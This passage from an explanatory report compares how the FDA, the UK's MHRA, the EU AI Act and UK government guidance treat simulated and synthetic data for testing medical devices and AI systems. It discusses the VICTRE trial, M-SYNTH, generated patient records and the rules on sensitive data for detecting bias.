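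The company sets goals for the model's credibility before it gathers the evidence, so that it can't find a 20% error and then decide that 20% is acceptable. The evidence can include checks of the code, laboratory experiments, comparisons with individual patients, and comparisons between simulated and real populations.

The framework applies to models built on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models. It covers a program that computes how X-rays pass through a breast, but not a neural network trained to generate realistic mammograms, although a company could use either to make test images.

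In 2018, FDA scientist Aldo Badano and colleagues published VICTRE, a physics-based simulation of a clinical trial. It compared ordinary digital mammography with digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. The researchers generated 2,986 virtual patients with a realistic mix of breast sizes and densities, and inserted masses or clusters of calcium deposits in some of them. Software then simulated both kinds of imaging, and computer programs read the images in place of radiologists.

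The researchers measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with a lesion as more suspicious than one without. They compared the results with those of an earlier trial that used real patients and radiologists.

| Lesion | Gain in AUC from tomosynthesis, simulated trial | Gain in AUC, human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Masses | 0.090 (standard error 0.008) | 0.065 (standard error 0.017) |
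| Calcium deposits | 0.027 (standard error 0.004) | −0.047 (standard error 0.032) |

Badano and colleagues called the two trials consistent because the gain was larger for masses in both. For calcium deposits, however, tomosynthesis did better in the simulated trial and ordinary mammography did better in the human trial. The two results, −0.047 and 0.027, differ by 0.074, or about 2.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. The simulated readers also knew where a lesion would be if there was one, so they didn't have to search the image as a radiologist would. VICTRE is good evidence that a simulation can reach the right overall conclusion about a device, but not that it can replace readers and patients for every kind of lesion.

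VICTRE tested an imaging method, not an AI system. In 2023, Elena Sizikova and colleagues at the FDA used VICTRE's software to create M-SYNTH, a set of simulated mammograms for testing AI. They varied breast density, the size and density of the mass, and the X-ray dose. As expected, an AI detector did worse in denser breasts and better with denser masses. A tester could use such images to find the conditions in which a detector starts to fail, and then look for real patients who match them.

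The FDA still expects evidence from data that represent the patients a device is for. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices, the agency asks for test data independent of the data used in development, and for results in relevant subgroups. Synthetic patients can't meet the independence requirement if their generator was trained on the developer's own training records, no matter how many it produces.

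### The British medicines regulator

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has worked on generated patient records, which can't be checked against physical laws. In 2020, Allan Tucker and colleagues, from Brunel University and the MHRA's patient-data service, described a generator of records for testing health software. It was trained on GP records and used a Bayesian network, a model that represents which variables depend on which. They compared the generated records with the originals on the distribution of each variable, the relationships between variables and the performance of classifiers. They found no significant differences, and a low risk of producing a record nearly identical to a real patient's.

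This helps companies try out software without access to confidential records, but it doesn't show that the synthetic records represent patients missing from the originals.

In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, test sets must be independent of training sets, the data should represent the intended patients, and the tests should reflect clinical conditions. There is no separate standard for synthetic data, so a British developer who wants to rely on synthetic patient data has to show that it meets the general standard.

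### When the EU allows sensitive data

Under Article 10(5) of the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, a developer of a high-risk system may use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't do the job effectively. These categories include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. The developer must also limit access to the personal data, not share it with others, delete it when it is no longer needed, and record why other data wouldn't work.

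A bank that wants to know whether its credit model disadvantages an ethnic group can first test the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This requires no records of anyone's ethnicity. But such pairs can't reveal a bias that works through applicants' addresses, which would be a good reason to ask for real data.

It is less clear that generating whole applicants avoids the use of sensitive data, because a generator can learn how ethnicity relates to addresses and income only from data that record all three. If the bank trains the generator on its own customers' ethnicity, it is already using the sensitive data that the rule protects. Public statistics or a generator from another organisation could avoid this, but the bank would then have to judge whether they fit its own applicants. Generated records can hide differences between groups. Tests on census records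 generated by IBM's AITEST missed most of a gap between men and women that the real records revealed.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rule to a new Article 4a, as part of a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 4a would also let organisations use sensitive data to check systems that are not high-risk, including systems they use but did not develop. The proposal kept the condition on synthetic data, but required the use of sensitive data to be "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary", a change that EU member states opposed in their negotiating position. The omnibus has since entered into force, according to a headline accompanying ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A company relying on the exception therefore has to follow the amended Act, not the 2024 text or the Commission's proposal.

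### How the requirements compare

The UK government's *AI Insights* is advice, not regulation, but it addresses generators more directly than the AI Act does. It tells teams to measure how much the synthetic distribution differs from the real one, and to keep versions of each synthetic dataset so that others can evaluate and recreate it. It warns about synthetic test data configured like the training data, and that rebalancing a dataset for one group can introduce bias elsewhere. It describes synthetic data as a complement to real-world testing.

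| Rules or guidance | What developers must show about the generator | Real evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules | Its scope, limits and uncertainty, and the reasons for differences from physical tests | Track and real-world tests, then monitoring on the road | An approval authority under Regulation No. 185; under the global regulation, it depends on the country |
| FDA framework | Credibility in proportion to the risk of relying on it, for physics-based models | Depends on the model's role | FDA reviewers |
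| MHRA's joint principles | Nothing specific to generators | Data that represent the intended patients | Independent approved bodies for all but the lowest-risk devices |
| EU AI Act, on detecting bias | Why synthetic data would not be enough, if the developer wants to use sensitive data | Sensitive data only as an exception | The developer for many high-risk systems, outside bodies for some; market authorities can investigate |
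| *AI Insights* | Its versions and how closely its output matches real data | Recommended alongside synthetic data | No outside body |

None of these sets a general minimum for agreement between generated and real results. A manufacturer could report a rank correlation of 0.9 from five models, or a difference of 2 percentage points measured on dry roads, and the reviewer would have to decide whether it was enough. The FDA's practice of setting the goal before seeing the results would help too, if the goal covers the groups and conditions in the claim and the real sample is large enough to show a failure to meet it.
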